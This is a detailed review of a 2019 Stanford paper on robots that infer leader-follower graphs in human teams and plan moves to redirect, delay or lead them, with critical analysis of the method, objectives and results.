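# "Influencing Leading and Following in Human-Robot Teams" (Kwon, Li, Bucquet and Sadigh, 2019)

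## The paper, its problem and its test game

In *Influencing Leading and Following in Human-Robot Teams* (2019), Minae Kwon, Mengxi Li, Alexandre Bucquet and Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford University describe a robot that watches a group move, infers who is following whom, and moves to change where the group goes. The work belongs to human-robot interaction, the branch of robotics that studies how robots and people act around one another. Influence here means changing a person's behaviour to serve the robot's objective. Earlier research on influence had mostly dealt with one robot and one person. Kwon and colleagues studied groups and tested their robot on three tasks: changing who follows whom, distracting a team from its goal, and leading a team to the best available goal.

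Kwon and colleagues presented the paper at the Robotics: Science and Systems (RSS) conference in Freiburg, Germany, held from 22 to 26 June 2019. Kwon and Li contributed equally, and the authors are listed in random order. A Stanford AI Lab blog post gives a shorter account for general readers. Li, Kwon and Sadigh (2021) published an extended version under the same title in the journal *Autonomous Robots*. It adds a second game, in which agents hunt and flee one another, and trials of that game with human participants. The same material makes up chapter 4 of Li's doctoral thesis, *Learning to Adapt for Intelligent Robot Behavior* (2023), after two chapters on robots that adapt to individual users.

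### Leading without speaking

The journal version opens with a search-and-rescue mission. A team of people plans to rescue survivors from two islands and is heading for the one on the left. A quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, has gathered information the team lacks, which shows that the team should go right instead. The drone cannot communicate directly with the team, so it can guide them only by where it flies.

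How hard this is depends on the team. If one volunteer leads and the rest follow, the drone only has to redirect the leader, but if each volunteer chose the left island independently, redirecting one of them achieves very little. So the drone needs some model of how the volunteers influence one another before it can choose a useful move.

Much of human-robot interaction avoids this difficulty by fixing the roles in advance. When a robot learns a task from demonstrations, the human leads and the robot follows; the roles are also fixed when a robot tutors or assists someone. Li and colleagues object that fixed roles are not always feasible when the surroundings change or the interaction goes on for a long time. The drone is worth following only once it has found something, and a volunteer may make the next discovery. In *Influencing Human Robot Teams*, the abstract of a poster on the project,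 Sadigh calls fixed roles a key barrier to fluent teamwork, since people in successful teams take, give up or share the lead as the task changes. The poster, by Kwon, Li and colleagues with Sanjay Lall as an additional author, reports a variant of the test in which either a human or the robot, chosen at random, knew the preferred goal. This gave every teammate a reason to switch roles from round to round.

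The drone could instead model each volunteer separately, predicting what each will do and working out how to influence each in turn. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, this method does not scale to larger teams, and a robot cannot do the computation quickly enough while the team is moving. A robot could also learn a policy, a rule that maps its observations directly to actions, without modeling people at all. This could work for a team of constant size, but when a volunteer joins or leaves, the size of the policy's input can change, and the designers then have to retrain it.

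The third objection is weaker than the first two because it concerns a particular design, not the problem itself, and some neural networks can handle varying numbers of agents. Li and colleagues discuss networks that use attention, which lets a network learn how much each agent matters to each other agent. They set these networks aside because they generally have more parameters and so need more training data, but consider them a promising direction for later work on human teams.

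The paper models the relations between people. A driver in traffic follows the car in front, and a volunteer follows whoever seems to know the way. A robot can use such patterns to predict much of what a group will do next without fully modeling what each member wants.

### One car and one driver

Sadigh had already worked on robots that plan around their own effect on a person. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Shankar Sastry, Sanjit Seshia and Anca Dragan started from a fault in the usual design of autonomous cars. These cars predict where other drivers will go and plan to stay out of their way, which makes their driving defensive and hard for other people to read. The prediction also doesn't account for how drivers react to the car. For example, when a car starts to nudge into the next lane, the cars there slow down, as Sadigh describes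 in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (2020).

A car that takes such reactions into account can exploit them. A car using Sadigh and colleagues' planner merged in front of a driver to make the driver slow down, blocked two lanes to get a driver to move to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first. These manoeuvres came out of an optimisation in which the car could affect the human's reaction, and nobody had programmed them as signals.

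Sadigh sets out the reasoning in full in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), a doctoral dissertation at Berkeley. Car and driver each have a reward function, a numerical score for how well things go for that party, and neither knows the other's. Strictly, this is a game with incomplete information, and solving it means finding an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither party would gain by changing only its own. Sadigh abandoned this as a practical method because the computation is prohibitive even when the possible states and actions are discrete, and because people in traffic do not seem to reason that way.

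The replacement is a Stackelberg game, in which one party acts first and the other responds. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) describes the usual arrangement in robotics: the robot chooses its actions, and the human then selects a response to them. Write x for the present state of the road, r for the car's planned steering and acceleration over a short stretch of time, and h for the driver's. The driver's predicted response is

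H(x, r) = the h that maximises R_H(x, r, h),

where R_H is the driver's total reward over that stretch. The car then chooses

the r that maximises R_R(x, r, H(x, r)),

where R_R is the car's own total reward. The driver's response sits inside the car's objective, so every plan that the car considers comes with a prediction of what the driver will do about it. The car carries out the first step of its best plan and then plans afresh.

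To obtain R_H, Sadigh used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain recorded behaviour. The function was a weighted sum of features such as distance from the edge of the road, speed relative to the limit, and nearness to other cars. The recordings came from a single driver, but the user study still suggested that the car could bring about the changes it planned for. In a later journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues also had the car probe the driver. For instance, it might inch forward at an intersection and learn from the driver's reaction.

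*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), which Sadigh and Dragan co-wrote, criticises the model for treating the human as a pure follower. The model assumes that the driver takes the car's future path as given and accommodates it, without trying to influence the car in return. It also assumes that the driver sees that path in advance or predicts it exactly. Sadigh had already conceded in her dissertation that the model would fail in adversarial situations, but she argued that people can predict what a car is about to do well enough over short stretches of everyday driving.

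Groups add a further difficulty. With one driver, the robot needs to predict only one best response for each candidate plan, but with five people, each person's best response depends on what the other four do. The robot then faces the equilibrium problem that the Stackelberg simplification was meant to avoid. More generally, Li and colleagues argue that keeping an estimate of each person's state and optimising against it often becomes intractable as the group grows. Their own method infers only whom or what each person is following, not anyone's reward function.

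In a Stackelberg game, the "leader" is whoever commits to an action first, but in the work on teams, an agent's leader is whatever that agent is moving toward. A robot can therefore lead in the first sense, by planning first based on a predicted reaction, and still have nobody following it.

### Flocks

Modelling a large group can take little computation. Researchers who study flocks and swarms usually assume that all members are alike and follow one fairly simple rule, in which each member turns to match its neighbours' heading and stays near them without colliding, with some noise added. In such a group an informed member can lead without announcing itself, because its neighbours align with it and their neighbours align with them. Li and colleagues cite a 2005 finding by Iain Couzin and others that a small proportion of informed animals can guide a group, and that larger groups need a smaller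 proportion.

If people aligned with those around them as a flock does, the drone's problem would be nearly solved. It could fly steadily toward the right-hand island and wait for the alignment to spread. Li and colleagues hold that flock models are too simple to capture the social dynamics of human teams, so their results are hard to apply to them. A rule of general alignment cannot describe a volunteer who follows one particular teammate and ignores another who is closer. But the experiments differ less from flock models than this argument suggests, because the simulated humans whom the robot tries to lead or distract also share a single rule, which combines a pull toward a goal with a pull toward the centre of the crowd.

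The paper is more closely related to research on ad hoc teamwork, where an agent must cooperate with teammates it has never met, as the rescue drone must. Much of that research is about identifying what type of teammate the agent has, whereas the Stanford group looked for one particular structure in the whole team.

### The pursuit-evasion game

To test the idea, the researchers reduced the rescue to a pursuit-evasion game on a plane. The players are pursuers who try to capture evaders. The name is slightly misleading because the evaders, which the researchers call goals, never move. The goals represent places where survivors might be. At each step, a player can move up, down, left or right, or stay still. The players capture a goal when all of them collide with it. They cannot discuss which goal to pursue, so they can only agree through their movements.

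The team experiments in the journal version loosen the rule on capture. A game with n players has one robot and n − 1 simulated humans, and n − 2 of those humans must reach a goal at the same time to capture it. With four players, two of the three humans are enough. This matters most when the robot is trying to delay the team, because it can no longer succeed just by blocking one player. The playing area measures 500 by 500 units, and a game lasts at most 1,000 steps. A human moves one unit per step and the robot moves five. This large advantage makes it much easier for the robot to get ahead of a player than if both moved at the same speed, though a drone might well be faster than people on foot.

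Every player has exactly one leader at any moment, which may be a goal or another player. If I is the set of players and G the set of goals, the leader l(i) of player i is a member of G or of I. For example, if player 2 is heading for goal g1 and player 3 is following player 2, then l(2) = g1 and l(3) = 2. Counting goals as leaders lets one notation cover both a person who has chosen a destination and a person who has chosen someone to follow. Players may change leaders at any time. Kwon and colleagues rule out players following themselves, and they do not expect circles, in which each player follows the next and nobody is heading for a goal.

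They also assume that following is transitive. If player 3 follows player 2 and player 2 follows g1, then player 3 is implicitly heading for g1 too. Player 3 will end up there if nothing changes, whether or not it knows which goal that is. Transitivity lets the robot influence a group, because redirecting player 2 also redirects player 3 as long as player 3 keeps following.

All the players can see one another's positions and velocities, but neither they nor the robot can see who is following whom. The robot has to infer this from movement. With two players and two goals, the players may be heading for the same goal or different ones, or one may be following the other, who is heading for a goal. Suppose player 1 walks toward g1 with player 2 a little way behind. Player 2 may be following player 1 or may have chosen g1 independently, and the two cases can look identical at first. If player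 1 then turns away, player 2 will turn too if it is following, but will otherwise keep walking toward g1. To move the pair to the other goal, the robot has to judge which case it faces before player 1 turns. Li and colleagues trained a neural network on recorded games to make this judgment and combined its estimates into a graph of the whole team.

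## How the robot infers who is following whom

Li and colleagues treat identifying whom a player is following as a classification problem. They use supervised learning, training a network on examples labeled with the right answer. Ordinary recordings of teamwork don't include these labels, so the researchers staged games in which they had set the answer beforehand. The details and figures come from the journal version, and Li's thesis gives the same formulas and accuracy table.

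### The training games

The researchers recruited people in pairs and randomly assigned each person a leader, either the other player or a goal. Participants played in a web browser with the arrow keys, and their only instruction was to move toward their leader. The researchers collected 186 games, covering all three possible arrangements: one player following the other, both heading independently for the same goal, or each heading for a different one.

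That is very little data for a neural network, so they added 5,000 games between simulated humans for each arrangement. This made 15,000 games for two players and 35,000 for three.

The simulated humans move by a potential field, a method from robot path planning. It treats the plane as a landscape in which the player always walks downhill. The player's leader lies at the bottom of a hollow, and every other player and goal is a hill. At position q, the height of the landscape is

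U(q) = Σ θ_i U_att,i(q) + Σ θ_j U_rep,j(q),

where the first sum runs over whatever attracts the player, the second over whatever repels it, and the θs are weights. The player moves in the direction −∇U(q), the steepest way down. For a leader at position q_i, the attraction is

U_att,i(q) = ½ ε ‖q − q_i‖².

The resulting pull is ε(q_i − q), which points straight at the leader and doubles when the distance doubles. Repulsion works only at close range. If γ is the distance from the player to the nearest point of an obstacle, and γ0 is the range of the repulsion, then

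U_rep(q) = ½ η (1/γ − 1/γ0)² when γ < γ0, and 0 otherwise.

The push away from the obstacle has strength η(1/γ − 1/γ0)/γ². It is zero at the edge of the range and grows without limit as the player gets closer. (The journal version gives this push as the gradient of U_rep, but it should be the negative gradient.) The constant ε sets the strength of attraction and η sets the strength of repulsion. Players keep a greater distance when η and γ0 are larger. The simulated humans whom the robot later tries to influence move by the same formula, with different attractions.

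A simulated follower therefore heads straight for its leader and swerves only when something else is close. Li and colleagues found this a good approximation of how their participants behaved, whose instructions were equally simple. But it also means the network learned from very obedient followers. A volunteer on a rescue mission may hesitate between two teammates, or hang back to see who seems to know the way, and neither the simulated players nor the participants had any reason to do so.

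### From movements to scores

Kwon and colleagues built their network from long short-term memory (LSTM) modules. An LSTM reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. At each step, learned gates control how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new input to add, and how much of the result to pass on. LSTMs suit this problem because the best evidence of following is often spread over time, as when player 1 turns and player 2 turns the same way a few steps later. The input is the position of each player and goal throughout the game, which the researchers normalised, centred on zero and reduced to fewer time steps. The modules were small, with a memory of 64 numbers (a hidden dimension of 64).

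The robot uses a player-player module, which takes the movements of two players and scores how likely one is to be following the other, and a player-goal module, which does the same for a player and a goal. To find player 2's leader in a game with one other player and two goals, the robot runs the player-player module once and the player-goal module twice, which gives one score for each candidate. If a third player joins, it runs another copy of the player-player module, and if a goal disappears, it drops a copy of the player-goal module. The network therefore needs no retraining when the team changes size, unlike a policy with a fixed number of inputs.

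A softmax layer then turns the scores into probabilities. If s_j is the score of candidate j, the leadership score is

w(i,j) = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k),

where the sum runs over all the candidates for player i's leader. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In an example on the project poster by Kwon and colleagues, player 2 gets 0.05 for each of two goals, 0.90 for another player and 0.00 for itself. During training, the network's penalty for each example is the cross-entropy loss, −log w(i,j), where j is the true leader. The penalty is small when the network gives the true leader a high probability and very large when it confidently picks someone else.

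A drawback of the modular design is that each module receives only one pair. Suppose players 1 and 3 walk side by side with player 2 behind them. The two copies of the module that compare player 2 with players 1 and 3 get almost the same input, and neither can take account of the other candidate, so the softmax can only split the probability between them. The design assumes that local interactions between pairs can explain a group's behaviour, and Li and colleagues concede that this assumption weakens as groups grow.

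On two-player simulated games, the network was 80% accurate in training and 83% accurate in validation, which used games it had not trained on. For the other two training sets (three-player simulated games, and a mixture of simulated and human two-player games), the researchers report a single pair of figures, 97% in training and 75% in validation. A gap that wide usually means a network has partly memorised its training examples.

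### From scores to a graph

The robot computes w(i,j) for every player i and every candidate j, and draws an arrow from i to j with that weight. With n players and m goals there are n(n − 1 + m) arrows, so with two goals, five players give 30 arrows and ten players give 110. Computation time grows quadratically with the number of players, but adding one player to an existing graph takes only linear time, which is milliseconds in practice according to the Stanford AI Lab post.

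The robot then prunes the graph so that each player has one leader. It keeps each player's strongest arrow unless that would complete a cycle, in which case it keeps the next strongest. Li and colleagues call the result the maximum-likelihood leader-follower graph. They calculate a graph's likelihood by multiplying the weights of its arrows, which assumes that the players' choices of leader are independent.

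The greedy rule doesn't always find the graph with the highest likelihood, as an invented example with three players and two goals shows.

| Player | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | g1 | g2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.55 | – | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | – | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Each row gives one player's probabilities for its possible leaders. Player 1's most likely leader is player 2, player 2's is player 1, and player 3's is player 2. Players 1 and 2 would then be following each other, so one of them has to switch to its next most likely leader, which is g1 for both. If player 1 switches, the likelihood of the graph is 0.40 × 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.132. If player 2 switches, it is 0.45 × 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.0675, about half as high.

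A robot that works through the players in numerical order gets the worse graph. It gives player 1 its first choice, finds the cycle when it reaches player 2, and sends player 2 to g1. Starting with the strongest arrow overall would give the better graph here, but not always. The better graph depends on how much likelihood each player loses by switching, and a player with a very strong first choice may have a second choice that is nearly as strong. The paper does not specify an order.

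All three players end up at g1 in both graphs, so choosing the worse graph would not change the robot's prediction of the team's destination. But if the robot is trying to change that destination, the mistake could lead it to redirect the wrong player. In the better graph, player 3 follows player 2, who follows player 1, so redirecting player 1 should bring the others along. In the worse graph, players 1 and 3 both follow player 2, so the robot would pick player 2 as the most influential leader. If the better graph is correct, redirecting player 2 brings only player 3, while player 1 continues to g1.

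Edmonds' algorithm, which inspired the greedy rule, avoids this problem. It finds the maximum-weight arborescence, the heaviest cycle-free graph in which every node has a single path to a common root. The algorithm maximizes a sum of weights, but the likelihood is a product of leadership scores, so each weight has to be the logarithm of a score. Like the greedy rule, the algorithm starts from each player's strongest arrow. When it finds a cycle, it shrinks the cycle to a single node, gives every arrow leading out of it a new weight that reflects what the player would lose by switching to that arrow, and solves the smaller problem. In the example, it would compare 0.40/0.45 for player 1 with 0.25/0.55 for player 2 and switch player 1, whose ratio is higher.

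Li and colleagues explain that they modified the algorithm because an arborescence must be a tree, which they consider more restrictive than their own graph. This is puzzling because their own requirements also make the graph a tree. They add a root node to which every goal points, require each player to have exactly one leader, and allow no cycles. The two methods therefore choose from the same set of graphs, and only Edmonds' algorithm is certain to choose the best. The poster describes extracting the maximum-weight arborescence itself, so the group seems to have used both methods at different times.

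### How often the graph is right

Li and colleagues tested the graph by extracting it at every time step of a game and comparing it with the leaders they had assigned, for each of three ways of training the network. The figures are proportions of correct answers.

| Training games | 3 simulated players | 4 simulated players | 5 simulated players | 2 humans | 3 humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two simulated players | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
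| Three simulated players | – | 0.53 | 0.50 | – | 0.63 |
| Two players, simulated and human | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Random guessing | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

The network beats random guessing in every test, and the margin may be slightly larger than it appears in the table. With two players and two goals, each player has three possible leaders, so a random guess should be right a third of the time. Li and colleagues instead get 0.44 by averaging ½, ½ and ⅓ over the three arrangements. They could get ½ only by excluding any goal that nobody is pursuing, and a robot watching the game could not know to exclude it.

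Training on three players instead of two improved accuracy in every test that allows a comparison. The largest gain was with three humans, where accuracy rose from 0.47 to 0.63. A two-player game has only one other player to follow, so a network trained on such games never has to choose between two possible human leaders. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, networks trained on larger games generalise better but require more data. The researchers used the network trained on three simulated players for their experiments on influence.

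Adding the human data raised accuracy on two humans from 0.68 to 0.69 and lowered it in every other test, including the one with three humans. On five simulated players it fell from 0.41 to 0.28. The researchers trained this network on the simulated games first and the human games afterwards, and it may have lost some of what it had learned from the simulations while fitting a much smaller and noisier set. The 186 two-player human games are a poor test of whether human data is useful. The best figure for three humans therefore comes from a network trained only on simulated games, and Li and colleagues do not report how many three-player human games are behind that figure.

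The same kind of network was far more accurate in the predator-prey game, where it had to identify which player each agent was hunting. After training on three-agent games, it reached a validation accuracy of 95.51% with simulated agents and 96.24% with people. Hunting is probably easier to recognise because the prey runs away, whereas a leader may move the same way with or without a follower. This suggests that much of the error in the leader-follower graph comes from the ambiguity of following and not from a weakness of LSTMs.

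For teams of four or five, the robot picks the right leader for a player about half the time, and it gets the whole graph right much less often. If errors were independent, a network with an accuracy of 0.50 would get all five players' leaders right about 3% of the time. Errors are unlikely to be independent, but a robot still shouldn't rely on a long chain of inferred followers.

Some errors do little harm. If player 3 is following player 2 to g1 but the graph shows player 3 heading for g1 directly, the graph still gives the right destination. The accuracy figures also include the start of each game, when the players have hardly moved and the robot has little evidence. Since the robot can rebuild the graph as the game proceeds, a brief mistake may send it only a few steps in the wrong direction. It can also plan with the leadership scores themselves, which keep some of the uncertainty that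 the pruned graph discards.

A robot can use such a graph to make small, reversible moves while it keeps watching, but the graph would be a weak basis for a single high-stakes decision, such as sending the drone across the water to intercept one volunteer on the assumption that the rest will follow.

### Inferring leaders without labels

Li and colleagues told people whom to follow, so they avoided the question of what makes an individual a leader, which has troubled research on animal groups. *Anatomy of Leadership in Collective Behaviour* (2018) argues that position in the group, social hierarchy, information flow and influence each fail to capture leadership on their own. In *Emergence and Collapse of Leader-Follower Flocks through Phantom Targets* (2026), a simple simulation, leaders emerged in flocks whose members all obeyed the same rules. Three criteria for identifying the leader (being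 in front, having a stable heading, and having started the formation) agreed in only 79% of the flocks. Outside a staged game, a robot's accuracy at finding leaders would therefore depend partly on the definition of leadership used to check it.

Game theory offers a definition of leadership that needs no labelled examples. Khan and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Leadership Inference for Multi-Agent Interactions*, define the leader in the Stackelberg sense, as the party that commits first. The leader need not be in front, since a driver who tailgates may be forcing the car ahead to react. Their method keeps a set of hypotheses, each pairing a possible state of the game with a guess about which of two agents leads. For each hypothesis, it solves the Stackelberg game with that leader to predict where the agents should go next. Hypotheses whose predictions match the observed movement gain weight,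 and the method eventually drops the others. The probability that an agent leads is the share of the weight on hypotheses in which it is the leader. The method also assumes a 2% probability at each step that the leader changes.

Kwon et al. tested the method on a game in which a shepherd, the true leader, wants the sheep near the barn, and the sheep wants to be near the shepherd. Over 100 simulations, the method at first identified the sheep as the leader, then correctly favoured the shepherd between about 1.5 and 3.5 seconds. It became completely uncertain after 4.5 seconds, when the agents were close to the barn and noise outweighed their deliberate movements. In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre, the probability of leadership shifted from the car in front to the car that passed it, as the rules of the road would suggest.

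The method needs no labels, but it relies on the strong assumption that the robot knows in advance what both agents want. It is also slow, taking 0.82 seconds per step with 50 hypotheses, while a self-driving car needs an answer in less than a tenth of a second. The greatest obstacle to using it for teams is that it handles only two agents, and the number of possible hierarchies grows exponentially as agents are added. Li and colleagues' network is less principled and often wrong, but it can produce a graph of five players in milliseconds.

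A lighter version of the game-theoretic approach appears in the work of He, Dong and Li (2025), in *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*. Here a driver at an intersection is either a leader, who expects the other car to yield, or a follower, who chooses the action with the best worst case. An autonomous car predicts where the driver would be in each role and updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

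P(role | all observations) ∝ P(latest observation | role) × P(role | earlier observations).

A driver's role can change as the driver forms a view of the car's role. When both cars used the model with their initial roles, their estimates of each other's roles quickly became correct. But the human drivers were simulated with the same model the car used to interpret them, which makes the inference much easier than it would be with real drivers.

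Other methods use only recorded movements. *Interacting Particle Systems on Networks* (2024) accurately recovers a network of 20 agents with two leaders from 100 sample trajectories. With 15, it could still separate leaders from followers but could not reliably recover the network. A drone joining unfamiliar volunteers would have no recordings of their past behaviour, which is a reason to train beforehand on other people, as Li and colleagues did. *MA-UITD* (2026) infers a separate reward function for each of two mice that had to reach the same place to get a reward. In a representative pair, the leader's inferred reward depended mainly on its own location, while the follower's depended more on closeness to its partner. Inferred rewards could help a robot judge what would make a follower stop following, which a leadership score does not show.

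All these methods infer leadership by watching. The prober in *On Swarm Leader Identification using Probing Policies* (2025) instead moves among a swarm and identifies its hidden leader from how the members respond. Li and colleagues' robot also moves among the players and could test an uncertain leader-follower link by disturbing the supposed leader, but it chooses its moves to influence the players rather than to find out who follows whom.

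## How the robot chooses its actions, and the results with simulated people

The robot uses the leader-follower graph to decide whom to target. To redirect a whole team, it picks the most influential leader, the player with the most followers, because those followers should change course too. If some players are already heading for the robot's preferred goal, it picks the player with the most followers from the rest. It then uses the leadership scores, w(i,j), to choose its next move.

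### The planner

For each of the five actions open to it, the robot predicts where all the players will be k steps later and runs the network on the predicted movements to get a new set of scores. Li and colleagues do not report the value of k. If w(i,j | a) is the predicted score after action a, the robot takes

the a that maximises F({w(i,j | a)}, {w(i,g | a)}),

where i and j range over the players, g ranges over the goals, and F is the objective that the designers have chosen. Writing R for the robot, i* for the most influential leader and g* for the best goal, the three objectives are as follows.

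| Task | What the robot maximises |
|---|---|
| Become the leader of player i | w(i,R) |
| Draw the most influential leader away from goal g | w(i*,R) − w(i*,g) |
| Bring the most influential leader to the best goal | w(i*,g*) |

Li and colleagues suggest other uses for the formula. A robot could break a link between two people by minimising the score on it, or unite a divided team by getting one subgroup to follow another. In their predator-prey game, the robot plans a whole sequence of k moves, carries out the first and then plans again. This is more thorough but takes more computation, since even three moves give 125 sequences to compare.

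The robot predicts the players' positions by assuming that everyone will keep moving at their present velocity for the next k steps. Each person's predicted path is therefore the same whatever the robot does, whereas the planner by Sadigh and colleagues for autonomous cars worked out how the driver would respond to each candidate plan. The robot then predicts its network's output after each action and picks the action for which that output most favors the robot as a leader. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* discusses the method alongside planners based on Stackelberg games, although the method's look-ahead doesn't include a follower's response.

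Li and colleagues do not discuss another consequence of this assumption. Each module of the network takes as input the movements of only one pair. If the people's predicted paths do not depend on the robot's action, and the goals never move, the robot's own raw score is the only one of the scores for player i*'s possible leaders that the action can change. The other leaders' probabilities change only because the softmax makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the network gives i* raw scores of 1 for g1 and 0 for g2, and the robot's raw score would be 0 after action A and 2 after action B.

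| Action | w(i*,R) | w(i*,g1) | w(i*,g2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

A robot that wants to draw i* away from g1 compares 0.21 − 0.58 with 0.67 − 0.24 and chooses B. It would have chosen B without subtracting anything, and this is true in general. If s_R and s_g are the raw scores of the robot and goal g, and C is the sum of the exponentials of every raw score except the robot's, then

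w(i*,R) − w(i*,g) = 1 − (C + exp(s_g)) / (C + exp(s_R)),

which rises whenever s_R rises. The second term in the objective never affects the choice.

The objective for leading a team has a more serious problem. If g2 is the best goal, maximising w(i*,g2) means choosing A, because 0.21 is more than 0.09. The robot would try to look as little like a leader as possible. In the experiments, Li and colleagues had the robot optimise both the probability that the target would follow it and the probability that the target would go to the best goal. Adding the two avoids this choice, but the sum also rises with s_R, so the location of the best goal would not affect which move the robot chose. The published formulas probably do not describe the whole method, since the Stanford AI Lab post shows the robot moving to the best goal and circling it to attract the leader, which does not follow from the formulas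 and the constant-velocity assumption alone.

Replanning partly makes up for this. If a player turns toward the robot, the next prediction starts from the player's new direction. But the robot can only detect such a reaction after it happens, and it cannot choose a move because of the reaction the move would cause.

Later work gives some idea of how much time a robot loses by ignoring its own plan when it predicts what a human will do. In *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024) simulated a robot arm and a human arm reaching for mugs and bottles on the same table. The simulated human switched to another kind of object when the robot seemed to be going for the same kind. Two versions of the planner differed only in whether the prediction of the human took the robot's plan into account. Over 1,000 trials, the robot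 that used its own plan in the prediction finished in 1.9 seconds on average, against 2.5 for the other. Its completion rate was almost the same (98.1% against 98.0%), and it had slightly more collisions (1.9% against 1.5%). In one trial it reached for a bottle straight away, and the human changed to a mug. The other robot headed for the nearest object and had to wait for the human to get out of the way. Pandya and colleagues programmed the human to be open to influence, so the size of the gain depends partly on that choice.

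In *CARE*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of planners for robots that carry loads behind a human guide. The guide may walk on, slow down or wait, depending on how well the robot is keeping up. A planner that scores every action against a single forecast of the guide's path can therefore pair an action with a response that the action would never produce. The problem is worse for the drone in the rescue example, because it flies only to produce a response.

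### The simulated people

In the influence experiments, the players and goals start in random positions. Unlike the followers in the training games, each simulated person is attracted to its own goal with a weight of 0.6 and to the centre of the crowd with a weight of 0.4. No one in these games follows another player in the sense that the network learned. Kwon and colleagues do not explain how a simulated person chooses its goal or when it switches goals.

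Apart from getting in someone's way, the robot can affect these simulated people only by shifting the centre of the crowd. If that centre is the average position of all the players, including the robot, then in a four-player game the robot has a quarter of the crowd's weight of 0.4, or 0.1, compared with 0.6 for the person's goal. The attraction also grows with distance, so a robot 300 units away would pull as hard as a goal 50 units away, and a robot right beside a person would hardly pull at all. Among real people, a leader's pull is more likely to weaken with distance. The network may identify a robot that stays just ahead of a simulated person as a leader, even though the robot has little effect on where that person goes.

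### Gaining a follower

Kwon and colleagues first tested whether the robot could get one simulated person to follow it instead of a goal. The robot chose actions to maximise w(i,R), the score for person i following the robot. Over ten runs of up to 600 steps, this score rose with time and averaged 73%, compared with 26% for a robot that moved at random.

The result shows that the planner can raise the number it is designed to raise. It is not independent evidence that anyone followed the robot, because the same network guided the robot and produced the score. The person's weights stayed at 0.6 and 0.4 throughout, and a robot five times as fast could have placed itself in front of someone who was walking to a goal anyway. A better measure would have been the person's path, such as how far it bent toward the robot compared with a run from the same starting position without the robot. Li and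 colleagues describe the task as a preliminary to the other two, which are evaluated by what happens in the game itself.

### Delaying a team

In the second task, the robot is an adversary that tries to make the game last as long as possible. The game ends when the players have captured every goal or run out of time. One version of the robot targets the closest player and another targets the most influential leader, and both try to get their target to follow them. Kwon and colleagues compared these with three baselines that don't use the network: moving at random, heading for a randomly chosen player to block their way, and going to the goal farthest from the players on average. They ran every strategy on the same 50 starting positions in each setting. The table gives the average game length in steps.

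| Players | Goals | Closest player | Most influential leader | Random moves | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 233 | 202 | 129 | 215 (blocking) |
| 4 | 1 | 211 | 239 | 156 | 213 (farthest goal) |
| 4 | 2 | 305 | 286 | 209 | 231 (blocking) |
| 4 | 3 | 289 | 220 | 206 | 226 (blocking) |
| 4 | 4 | 343 | 302 | 295 | 318 (blocking) |
| 5 | 2 | 461 | 415 | 389 | 455 (blocking) |
| 6 | 2 | 551 | 516 | 437 | 472 (blocking) |

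Li and colleagues conclude that the graph-based policies consistently outperform the others. One of the two comes first in each of the seven settings, but both beat all the baselines in only two. Targeting the closest player beats every baseline in six settings, and targeting the most influential leader does so in three. Comparing a policy with the best baseline, chosen after the fact, is a severe test. Both policies beat random moves in all seven settings, which would be unlikely if the policies had no effect.

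It is less clear that the graph helped. To target the closest player, the robot needs to know only where the players are and how its moves would change one leadership score. It doesn't need to prune arrows, count followers or assume that following is transitive. The graph adds a choice of target, and games were shorter with that choice in six of the seven settings. These figures give no evidence that the graph's choice helped, but they don't establish that it was worse, because if the two policies were equally good, one of them would still win in at least six of the seven settings about one time in eight.

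There are at least two possible reasons. The graph correctly identifies a player's leader only about half the time in games of this size, so the robot may often have targeted the wrong person. The simulated people also all follow the same rule, so there may have been no influential leader to find, even though a player who happens to have two others following it will look like one.

Some of the delay probably came from the robot obstructing players. In a sample game that Li and colleagues describe, players 1 and 2 start very close to g1 and could capture it easily, but the robot approaches player 2, gets in its way and eventually draws it to g2. The results with a single goal also suggest obstruction. In those games, the strategy of going to the farthest goal sends the robot to the only goal there is, so it cannot lure anyone away. Games still lasted 213 steps, compared with 156 for random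 moves and 124 for blocking one player, perhaps because the robot was standing where the team needed to be.

The number of players affected game length more than the robot's strategy did. When the robot moved randomly, the average game lasted 129 steps with three players and 437 with six. Targeting the closest player instead added 48 to 114 steps, depending on the setting. Li and colleagues explain that larger teams find it harder to agree on a goal. The rule for capturing a goal also gets stricter as teams grow, since all but one of the people must be there at once. A six-player game requires four of the five people, while a three-player game requires only one of the two, so the people in the smaller game do not need to agree and the robot only delays individuals.

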